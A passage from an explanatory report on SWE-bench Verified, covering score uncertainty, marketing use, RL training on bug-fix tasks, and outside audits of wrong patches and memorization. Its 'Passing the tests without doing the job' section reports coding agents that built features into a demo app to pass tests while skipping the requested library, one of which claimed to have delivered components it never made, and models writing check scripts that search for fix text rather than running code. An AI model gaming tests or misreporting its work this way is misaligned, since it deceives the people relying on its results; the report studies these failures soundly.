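This overstates the uncertainty, because the models attempt the same tasks, and only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. Suppose model A alone solves 25 tasks and model B alone solves 20. A leads by five of the 500 tasks, or one point. The standard error of this lead is about √45 ≈ 6.7 tasks, or 1.3 points, which is still larger than the lead.

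Bigger leads can be convincing, depending on how often the models disagree. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.7 points more than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's tests. This lead is about 2.6 standard errors if the two disagreed on 50 tasks, which chance is unlikely to explain, but only 1.7 if they disagreed on 120. Readers can't tell which case applies from an announcement that gives only two percentages, because they need the results for each task.

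Averaging several runs reduces the error from randomness in a model's replies, but not the error from the limited choice of tasks. The formula also assumes a random sample, whereas Verified consists of screened issues from 12 projects, with nearly half the issues coming from Django. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty about how a model would do on a company's own code.

In its launch notes for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats a one-point gap on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, as noise. It gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points for this test of scientific work, and describes its own result of 29.0% for an earlier model as matching the public leaderboard's 30.0% "within noise".

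Opus 5's score of 96.0% leaves 20 tasks unsolved, fewer than the 25 to 50 tasks (5% to 10% of Verified) that Epoch AI estimates contain errors. Either that estimate is too high or the models pass some tests that require details missing from the issue. Either way, the remaining 4% is too small and too unreliable to show which model is better at programming.

### Why the score suited marketing

In its 2024 engineering post, Anthropic gave three reasons for SWE-bench's popularity. The tasks came from real projects rather than job interviews or competitions. No model had yet passed 50% on Verified, so there was room to improve. The benchmark also tested a whole agent, so start-ups and open-source developers could raise their scores with better scaffolds. All three reasons made the score useful for marketing too, because customers could easily understand that a model had fixed about half of a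 set of real bugs, and companies of any size could hope to announce a record.

Business partners and the press repeated the scores. On the day of the launch, AWS reported the rise from 33% to 49% to its cloud customers in *Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and computer use* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the same figures and described an "arms race" to produce the best models for software developers. A year later, the benchmark was familiar enough for InfoQ to name it in a headline, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours* (2025).

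A small lead on Verified could support large claims about a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, launched in November 2025, scored 80.9%, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* reported Anthropic's claim that it was the best coding model in the world, and named Verified as the basis for it. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* said the score had cemented the model's position as the state of the art.

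Anthropic's bar chart made the lead look larger than it was. A press report quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5, promising an AI breakthrough* called the chart "somewhat misleading" because its scale ran from 70% to 82%. On that scale, the bar for Opus 4.5 is about 75% taller than Gemini 3 Pro's, though its score is only 6% higher.

Willison doubted that such margins meant much in practice. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* quotes him as saying that when his early access to Opus 4.5 ended, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. This is one programmer's experience, but the two models' scores were further apart than those of most rivals.

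Smaller companies used the ranking to attract customers. *Augment Code's #1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* invited readers to sign up for the start-up's product. The agent had scored 65.4%. Augment Code had copied the scaffold design from Anthropic's engineering post and, instead of its own models, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do the work and OpenAI's o1 to combine the results. The score fairly showed what the company could build from other companies' parts, but customers could learn less from it about the product on sale.

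The benchmark also let developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compare their models directly with those of the large American companies. Four Chinese open-weight models were in the bash-only top ten in February 2026. MiniMax M2.5 scored 75.8%, the same as Google's Gemini 3 Flash and three points more than GPT-5.2. GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.2, and Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were within two points of it. These scores gave customers a simple reason to consider running a model themselves instead of paying for a service.

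There is less direct evidence about what buyers did with the score. Ganhotra's 2026 article describes Verified as a regular part of sales presentations, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The survey suggests that benchmarks influence purchases, but it covers benchmarks in general and does not show how much Verified mattered. The article also gives a hypothetical example of a director who reorganizes a team after seeing "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation.

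Sellers, at least, kept using the Verified score after Anthropic stopped promoting it. DataNorth's guide to the newly released Opus 5, *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic*, summed up the model in one sentence that listed its 96.0% on Verified between the amount of text it can read and its price.

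## How effort moved from scaffolds into model training (2025 to 2026)

In July 2025, the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold without the special tools and fixed plans that other teams had spent 2024 building. It gives the model only a shell and consists of about 100 lines of Python, plus roughly another 100 to manage its environment. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it resolved 65% of Verified. More elaborate scaffolds usually reached about 70%, according to SWE-bench's *Show HN* (2025), the team's post on the forum Hacker News.

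The scaffold mattered much more in 2024 than in 2025. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved over 60% more Lite tasks with SWE-agent's interface than with a plain shell. In 2025, replacing mini-SWE-agent with an elaborate scaffold raised the number of solved tasks by only about 8%. The two comparisons use different models and subsets, and a model that already solves most tasks has less room to improve, but the drop is still large.

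### Why a plain shell was enough

Scaffolds had become complicated because early models made elementary mistakes. The SWE-bench team recalls models that repeated a failed command unchanged, assumed that a command with no output had never run, and could not get the spacing right in their edits. mini-SWE-agent does nothing to prevent these mistakes, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have mostly avoided or corrected them itself. In *Show HN*, lieret, one of mini-SWE-agent's developers, attributed the change to training, saying that AI developers had optimized the models of 2024 for chatting and little else, but by 2025 were optimizing models to write code as agents.

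Other explanations also fit. Better reasoning and better tracking of long inputs would help with any long task, whether or not developers had trained the model as a coding agent. Contamination could produce the same pattern, because a model that has memorized a fix does not need good search tools to find the right file. Outside researchers have since looked for memorized solutions. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, point out that a high score on Verified could reflect general programming skill, skill at fixing issues only, a good fit with the benchmark's format and tools, contamination, or a mixture of these.

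Results on newer tasks suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can add original features to 91 repositories, and its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines. Remembering a bug fix would help little with these tasks. Every model on its leaderboard runs with mini-SWE-agent, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code resolved 31% of the tasks.

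### How a bug fix becomes a training exercise

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A SWE-bench task has everything this requires. The environment is the repository, installed in a Docker container. The model's actions are its commands and edits, which produce a patch. The fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests then provide the reward, so nobody has to read and judge the code.

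Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe one such training run in detail. Their company, Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 have the same form as SWE-bench tasks and 700 are command-line jobs.

Each training step begins with 16 tasks. The model attempts each one eight times, in a simple shell loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent, and the software runs the tests on all 128 results. It then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

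Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software then makes the model slightly more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly. The software leaves command output out of the adjustment because the model did not write it. Surge AI's run had 108 training steps, enough to go through the tasks about once.

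If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often when the task is hard and the reward is all or nothing. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets eight identical results in 43% of cases (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸), and one that succeeds 5% of the time gets them in 66%. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 tests for the requested change earned 0.25, but an attempt that broke any existing behavior earned nothing, even if it passed all 12. SWE-bench's scoring rule would give both attempts zero.

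A single reward at the end also gives little information about which actions helped. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which attempts averaged about 47 turns. The usual method gives every action the same credit, so it rewards pointless searches in a successful attempt and penalizes useful ones in a failed attempt. SWE-MILE reruns the tests in a second copy of the repository after each change, and credits or penalizes the action that made a test pass or fail. It also rewards the model for finding and opening relevant files, which can be the files that the gold patch edits. This feedback is more precise, but it favors the human programmer's fix over an equally good one in another file.

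Many teams use a simpler method that needs no reinforcement learning. They have a strong model attempt the tasks, keep only the attempts that pass the tests, and train a weaker model to imitate those attempts.

Both methods can teach a model to cheat if the repository's history still contains the human fix. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing this history and other traces of the solution from training tasks, as Cognition did when it tested Devin in 2024.

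### From 19,000 examples to 800,000 exercises

With the original benchmark, the SWE-bench team had released the 19,000 issues and fixes behind SWE-Llama. A model could imitate these fixes but could not practice on them, because they did not come with installed software and working tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presented the first set of real GitHub issues that did. Later sets were much larger:

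| Training set | Released | Tasks | Repositories | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | Real issues |
| SWE-smith | May 2025 | over 50,000 | 128 | Bugs added to working code |
| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | 100,000 | 5,200 | Real pull requests |
| SWE-Universe | February 2026 | 807,693 | 52,960 | Real pull requests |
| OpenSWE | March 2026 | 45,320 | 12,800 | Real pull requests |

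Members of the SWE-bench team created SWE-smith, which supplied material for training models on tasks like those in their benchmark. The SWE-bench website announced it with the words "Train your own models for software engineering agents." The tasks were cheap to make because SWE-smith added bugs to working code, so one installed copy of a project could serve for hundreds of tasks. SWE-smith needed 128 Docker images, compared with about 2,400 for SWE-Gym, and each task cost about two cents to set up, according to figures collected in *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Multi-SWE-RL, also from 2025, added tasks in other programming languages but was much smaller than the 2026 sets.

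The largest task sets became possible when AI agents began doing the installation work that had taken the SWE-bench team three or four months. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them down to about a million. For each one, a model separated the tests from the fix. An agent based on mini-SWE-agent then installed the project and wrote a script to check for the bug. As in SWE-bench's own task selection, the check had to fail on the old code and succeed on the fixed code. If the script didn't meet that standard, the agent tried again. About three-quarters of the candidates became usable tasks.

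SWE-Universe has 352 times as many tasks as SWE-bench, and some of them share its faults. The Qwen team found ambiguous descriptions, as well as tests that did not match the descriptions. It built another agent to judge task quality, and the agent's judgments agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The Scale-SWE team had four doctoral students check 100 of its tasks, and they found 94 sound.

### Higher scores on Verified and elsewhere

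Training on SWE-Universe raised scores on two versions of SWE-bench. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on half a million successful attempts by a larger one. The smaller model's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The skill therefore carried over to languages that Verified does not cover, but both benchmarks use the same kind of task, fixing an issue so that the code passes tests.

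Scale-SWE produced a bigger gain from a lower starting score. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of their tasks five times each. They then trained a small Qwen model on the 71,498 attempts they kept, which raised its score on Verified from 22% to 64%. They report no other benchmark, so their results cannot show whether the model improved at anything else.

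They repeated the procedure with two older training sets and got 54.8% with SWE-Gym and 54.6% with SWE-smith. Most of the 42-point gain therefore did not depend on the new tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 73.1% on Verified, and imitating it on any of the three sets gave the small model much of that ability.

Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, tested whether such gains reach other kinds of programming. They took seven public models whose developers had trained them to fix issues, and compared each with the model it started from. Three of the tests used code from Django, the project that supplies nearly half of Verified. The models had to write a missing method from its description, complete a half-written method, or repair a broken one. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

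| Model | Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
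| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Six of the seven models became slightly better at writing methods, but six became worse at repairing them, even though Verified consists mostly of repairs. SWE-agent-LM-7B collapsed partly because it failed to follow the instructions for formatting its answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models because they had learned to work in steps and the Django tests allowed only a single reply. The smaller changes could also be due to chance, since each model attempted each test only once.

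Mehta and colleagues found much better transfer when they tested their model as an agent. It improved on all six benchmarks. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark closest in form to the training tasks, where its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On DeepSWE, the benchmark of new features (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-Preview), its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent has up to ten hours to build a complete system, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks work, and the researchers ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. But four of the benchmarks came out after the company had collected its tasks, so the tasks could not have been copied from them.

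These two results are compatible, since Surge AI trained a much stronger model, mixed two types of task, and tested it on other jobs that involve exploring an environment and checking the work. *Hybrid-Gym* also suggests that such habits transfer. Xie and colleagues trained a model on exercises such as finding a function from its description and adding a comment to it. None of the exercises involved fixing an issue, yet the model's score rose by 25.4 points on Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark for writing tests, and 5.1 on one for building software libraries. Verified seems to reward searching a repository and editing files correctly, which are useful skills but only part of programming.

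*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that the two OpenSWE models scored 62.4% and 66.0% on Verified, and that training also improved their general code writing, mathematical reasoning and scientific knowledge.

### Three ways to use a benchmark in training

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on the benchmark's own tasks, training on other tasks of the same form, or using the score to choose which version of a model to keep. A launch announcement with a single percentage does not show which of these contributed.

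Training on the benchmark's own tasks makes the score misleading, because the model can learn the answers. Teams that built large training sets describe steps to avoid this. The Qwen team removed pull requests that appear in known benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues excluded every repository used in Verified, and Surge AI checked each of its tasks against all six benchmarks. Excluding whole repositories may be stricter than necessary, since Xie and colleagues found that training on the repositories used in the evaluation did not inflate their gains. But none of these steps affects what a model learned earlier from general text and code. The fix for an old Django bug is part of every later version of Django, so a model can learn it without seeing the SWE-bench task.

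Several developers report training on tasks of the same form. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 reinforcement learning environments built from issues and pull requests in nine programming languages. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes collecting pull requests and linked issues from GitHub and turning each into a problem statement, a Docker environment and a reward based on tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports a total of about 800,000 tasks. All three reports come from Chinese companies and do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models. Claude Sonnet 4's success with a plain shell is only indirect evidence that Anthropic does something similar.

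This kind of training is legitimate and benefits people who want bugs fixed, but it changes what a high score means. In 2023, few developers had trained models for the type of work SWE-bench tested. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of similar tasks may score well on Verified without being equally good at work it was not trained for.

Developers save many versions of a model during training and try different data and settings. They may then keep whichever version scores highest, which requires no training on the tasks. Part of that version's lead will be luck. If ten equally good versions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is more than some of the leads that companies have announced.

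Developers disclose little about this kind of selection. Mehta and colleagues disclose more than most. They say they decided in advance to report the final version and adjusted no settings using any of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tracked scores on Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual during training, and they report the peak score from one reinforcement-learning run, 42.0% on Multilingual. They do not say whether they used these scores to choose a model. In 2024, SWE-agent's creators had limited the problem by choosing settings on separate development tasks.

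### Passing the tests without doing the job

A reward based on tests covers only what the tests check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what agents deliver when they can run the tests while they work. At Microsoft, they asked GitHub's Copilot agent to take an interactive data table written with the web toolkit React and rebuild it in Angular, another toolkit. The instructions called for a reusable library of components that other programmers could add to their own applications. A library has nothing to click on by itself, so the 222 tests ran on a small demonstration application that was supposed to use the library.

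The agent did the job 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs it had no access to the tests, and it produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 it could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, but not its code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

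In runs with near-perfect scores, the library was often missing or unused. Ma and colleagues examined four functions of the table: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 12 runs, the agent had written at least one of them directly into the demonstration application. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one of GPT-5.5's runs, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a run where Claude had used its library properly, 12 of the 29 failed. In another run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single 1,758-line file and created no library, but reported that it had delivered the components.

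GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with test access, and Claude did so in two. Half of the runs with access included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude used its library properly in all three warned runs, while GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both warned runs in which it used the tests. With only one task and two models, the study shows that this can happen but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning is the cause. SWE-bench keeps its tests hidden while the agent works, so its results correspond most closely to the six runs without test access.

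The Qwen team found a similar problem when it asked models to write the scripts for its training tasks. Each script had to tell the old code from the fixed code, but some models wrote scripts that searched the files for the text of the fix without running the program. On a trial set of 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a script that told the two versions apart in 85.6% of cases, but the script did so by running the code in only 75.6%. The team added a detector to reject scripts that only searched for text, and trained its own model on attempts that had passed the detector. The gap between the two rates was four percentage points for that model, compared with ten for Claude Sonnet 4.

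Better checks also seem to have helped in Surge AI's training run. Before training, Kimi K2.7 Code's failed attempts on DeepSWE typically passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. They often failed because the model had dropped a requirement or tested only the cases its code already handled. The training tasks listed every requirement and tested each one. On the newly solved tasks that Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model implemented the whole specification and based its own tests on the request instead of its code. Training would still not have rewarded the model for meeting a requirement that no test covered, such as making a library that other programmers can reuse.

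## What outside researchers found behind the scores (2024 to 2026)

Most entrants to the SWE-bench leaderboard published their patches, so other researchers could check whether the patches that passed the tests were correct. Several groups did this from 2024 onward, while others studied how the models had found their answers.

### Passing patches that were wrong

One task comes from Seaborn, a package for drawing charts. A user wanted its curve-fitting function, PolyFit, to handle missing data. In the benchmark's test, values are missing from both the x and y lists. IBM's agent wrote a patch that drops the missing values from each list separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only one list has missing values.

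Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found weak tests by having GPT-4o write extra ones for tasks that at least one agent had solved. They ran each new test on the gold patch and on the agents' passing patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They concluded that 26 of Verified's 500 tasks had inadequate tests. Agents had 584 passing patches on those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the stronger tests.

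The scoring software also had a defect. It reads a log to determine which tests passed, and it sometimes treated a line of description as a test name, mostly in Django and SymPy. The test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks contained such errors, but correcting them overturned only 79 passes. Together, the new tests and the corrected software exposed 169 wrong passes among 45 leaderboard entries, an average of fewer than four tasks per entry, or about three-quarters of a percentage point.

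Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a larger effect with a simpler check. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. They ran every test in each project on all 877 passing patches by three leading agents on Verified. They ignored tests that only check formatting, and repeated the others to rule out unreliable ones. Sixty-eight patches, or 7.8%, broke something. One changed how Django encodes session data, so Django's existing decoding function could no longer read it.

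Running more of the existing tests can't catch a mistake that no programmer wrote a test for. The team therefore built a tool, PatchDiff, which asks a small OpenAI model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with another. PatchDiff found a difference between the agent's patch and the gold patch in 260 cases, or 29.6%. The table shows what would happen to the three scores if the patches that broke existing tests counted as failures, and what would happen if every patch that differed from the gold patch did:

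| Agent | Official score | Failing those that broke existing tests | Failing those that differed from the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too strict, because two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable. The researchers read 77 of the 260 patches closely and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. Half of the wrong ones fixed the issue but broke something else. In one SymPy task, for example, the program wrongly rejected coordinates as imaginary in one mode. The agent turned the check off in that mode, so SymPy then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

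They could not decide about the other 51. For instance, a Matplotlib user reported a crash when saving a figure for later use. The agent's patch prevented the crash but left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the gold patch kept the canvas available. It is unclear from the issue whether the user needed it. OpenAI had screened these tasks for clarity, yet for two-thirds of the disputed patches, the judgment depended on details missing from the issue.

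From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that the official scores were just over six points too high. If all the undecidable patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The much smaller figure from Yu and colleagues is best read as a minimum. Both groups examined the same OpenHands entry. The extra tests and corrected software lowered its score by 1.2 points, while running all of the projects' own tests lowered it by 3.8.

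All these patches came from agents that solved at most 62% of Verified, so the error rates may not apply to the models of 2026, which solve over 90%. Tests can also reject correct patches, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports this fault in at least 59.4% of the often-failed tasks the company audited. Weak tests raise scores and unfair tests lower them, so a score can be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

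### Patches that maintainers would not accept

A correct patch may still be one that a project would turn down. The SWE-bench paper had suspected this of SWE-Llama's "lucky" fix for Requests, but its authors did not ask the people who run the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study that did. ("PRs" are pull requests, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.)

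METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for running tests. It gave them patches from Epoch AI's runs of Verified that the automatic grader had marked as correct, and asked whether they would merge them. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches.

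The size of the jobs does not explain this, since the gold patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. The results from PatchDiff suggest one likely source of objections. Among the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues read, 21 differed from the gold patch because the agent had changed some behavior that the human programmer had left alone, and only 4 because the agent had left something out. Code with extra checks and special cases can pass every test, but the maintainers have to look after it from then on.

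METR's sample covers three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 tasks. It includes no tasks from Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified, although METR found that agents' pass rates on the sample were representative of the whole. Four maintainers are also too few to show how much maintainers differ from one another.

The comparison with human programmers is uneven too. A programmer can revise a pull request after reviewers object, but an agent attempting SWE-bench submits once and gets no reviewer feedback. A rejection therefore shows only that the patch was not ready to merge as it stood, and the agent might have been able to fix it after a comment or two.

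### Answers that were already in the issue

Agents sometimes passed because they had been given the solution. *SWE-bench+*, a 2024 study, examined the passing patches that SWE-agent had produced with GPT-4 on the full benchmark. The solution was in the text of the issue or its comments in 32.67% of cases, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026).

Critics objected to the inclusion of comments. SWE-bench stores early comments with each task, but its authors have said that evaluations do not use them, so an agent would not see a solution posted there. The percentage also covers only the tasks that agents solved. Xia and colleagues had found the exact fix in only 4.3% of all issues in Lite. Agents are more likely to solve a task that comes with its answer, so such tasks make up a larger share of solved tasks than of all tasks.

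A patch copied from the issue can still be correct, and a human programmer would copy it too, but having the fix available makes the task easier than "resolved a real GitHub issue" suggests. Without credit for the successes where the fix was in the issue, SWE-agent's score on the full benchmark would fall from 12.47% to about 8.4%.

Some agents could also find the human fix in the project history. Song cites a report of this leak on SWE-bench's GitHub page. Cognition had guarded against the same leak when it tested Devin.

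### Recalling code without seeing it

A model may also have memorized the answer during training. Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data for SWE-bench tasks, so they look for signs of memorization in what the model writes.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue's text and the project's name, but no code or list of files. They asked which file needed changing, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch edits. The best models, including OpenAI's o3, were right on up to 76% of the tasks in Verified. On 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, the best result was 53%. Some issues mention the path, so the team also calculated accuracy excluding those issues.

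In a second experiment, the team deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and showed the model the issue and the rest of the file. The model had to write the missing functions without being given their names. The team then split its answer into overlapping runs of five tokens and calculated the share that also appeared in the real code. The highest share was 35% on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 18% on other benchmarks.

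Both experiments assume that a skilled model should do about equally well on similar tasks, so an unusually good result on SWE-bench suggests memorization. This inference depends on the tasks being similar. Liang and colleagues checked some obvious differences. For example, Verified's repositories average 764 Python files, and those in a Microsoft set of C# tasks average 717 C# files, with issues of comparable length. But file counts do not measure how easy a project's layout is to guess. Someone who knows Django well could often name the right file from the subject of the issue, because Django's folders are organized by feature.

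Models that had read Django's code and documentation many times would also do well in both experiments, even if they had never seen the fixes. The 53% for outside projects shows how well a model can do with general familiarity. The 35% overlap covers the full benchmark as well as Verified, so it is not evidence that models had learned Verified's 500 tasks in particular. Either familiarity with the project or memory of the fixes would lead people to expect too much of models on a company's private code, which no model has read, but only memory of the fixes would make the score meaningless for Django too.

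Song looked for memorized fixes more directly. He had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions, assuming that its answers would vary a little unless it was reciting them. For two Django tasks, all five patches were identical and closely matched the gold patch. The model had seen only the issue, yet its patches fitted the code and passed the tests. It answered these two tasks in about five seconds without any analysis, while the six tasks where its answers varied took 16 to 21 seconds.

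Claude could hardly have guessed the surrounding lines that a patch must quote for the software to apply it, although a short fix with one obvious form could come out the same every time even without memorization. On a third task, from Astropy, Claude gave almost the same answer five times, but it was unlike the gold patch and could not be applied, so repeated answers don't prove that the model remembers the right one.

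Nine tasks are too few to show how common memorization is, especially since Song picked three of them because they had shown earlier signs of it. One of those three produced varied answers.

### Disguising the repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much memorization adds to a model's score. They changed how each repository looks but not what the program does, and tested models on both versions. A model that works from the code it is given should score almost as well on the altered version, while one that relies on recognizing the project should score lower.

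The disguise has four parts. First, one model rewrites the issue in different words and another checks that nothing important is missing. Second, a translation program replaces the project's own names, so Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite everywhere the agent looks. When the agent types a command using the new names, the program converts it back before running it. The last two parts affect only the files or passages that the gold patch changes. One puts functions in a different order, and the other rewrites code so that it looks different but behaves the same. The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the bug was still there.

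All the models worked through mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Original Verified | Disguised | Increase in actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Gemini's larger drop is not comparable with the others, because the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. The models tested were also small or older, and larger ones may have memorized more.

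Changing the names caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the three other models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and did not lower the other two. More than 80% of the additional actions were for finding and reading code, rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

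The disguise could lower a model's score even if the model had not memorized any fixes. The name QuerySet indicates what the code is for, while LedgerSuite suggests something else, so a programmer who had never seen Django might also find the disguised version harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from issues that arose after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

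They concluded that the disguise does not make tasks harder in themselves, but the result is too small to settle the point. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. That is a drop of only four or five from 19, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The amount of text the model read is more convincing evidence. The disguise increased it by 255% on Verified, compared with 22% on the new tasks. Familiar names evidently helped the model navigate the older projects.

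A separate experiment tested whether models had memorized the fixes. Experts gave each model a task's identification code and a few facts from the issue, then revealed more of the issue in rounds and noted any detail the model supplied before receiving it. Every model showed signs of memorization on more than 65% of Verified's tasks. Most of these cases seem to involve only the name of the right file or function, or the general idea of the repair, which a model that knows the project might work out. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models produced details of the patch or the tests, which are much harder to explain by general knowledge.

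The models still solved 75% to 92% as many tasks as before when names and layouts were disguised, so memory of those details does not account for most of the scores.

### Testing on new issues

A more direct remedy is to test models on issues newer than their training data, as the SWE-bench paper had suggested. Two projects from 2025, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, make this possible by regularly adding recent issues. Chen and colleagues took their 110 new tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 collection.

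With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on these tasks. Memory may not explain the whole difference of nearly 30 points. Disguising the Verified tasks lowered the model's score by 11 points, which still left it about twice as high as on the new tasks. The remaining gap could come from memory that survives the disguise or from the new tasks being harder. Verified's screening had favored small, clearly described changes, which may be less common among recent issues.

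Comparing models trained before and after a task's fix appeared would help to separate the two explanations. If the task is merely hard, its difficulty relative to other tasks should be about the same for both models. If the later model does much better on it than its other results would predict, memory is the more likely cause. The comparison requires many tasks from both before and after the models' training dates.

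New tasks also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues consider the renewed sets too small and narrow to represent the variety of real issues. With 110 tasks, a score of 17.3% is compatible with a true success rate of about 10% to 24%. Once developers train on data that includes the fixes, the new tasks carry the same risk as Verified. Leaderboard maintainers then have to replace them, so this month's score can't be compared directly with last year's. Companies that wanted to show steady progress on one number had a reason to stay with a fixed set.

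### What kind of work the tasks cover

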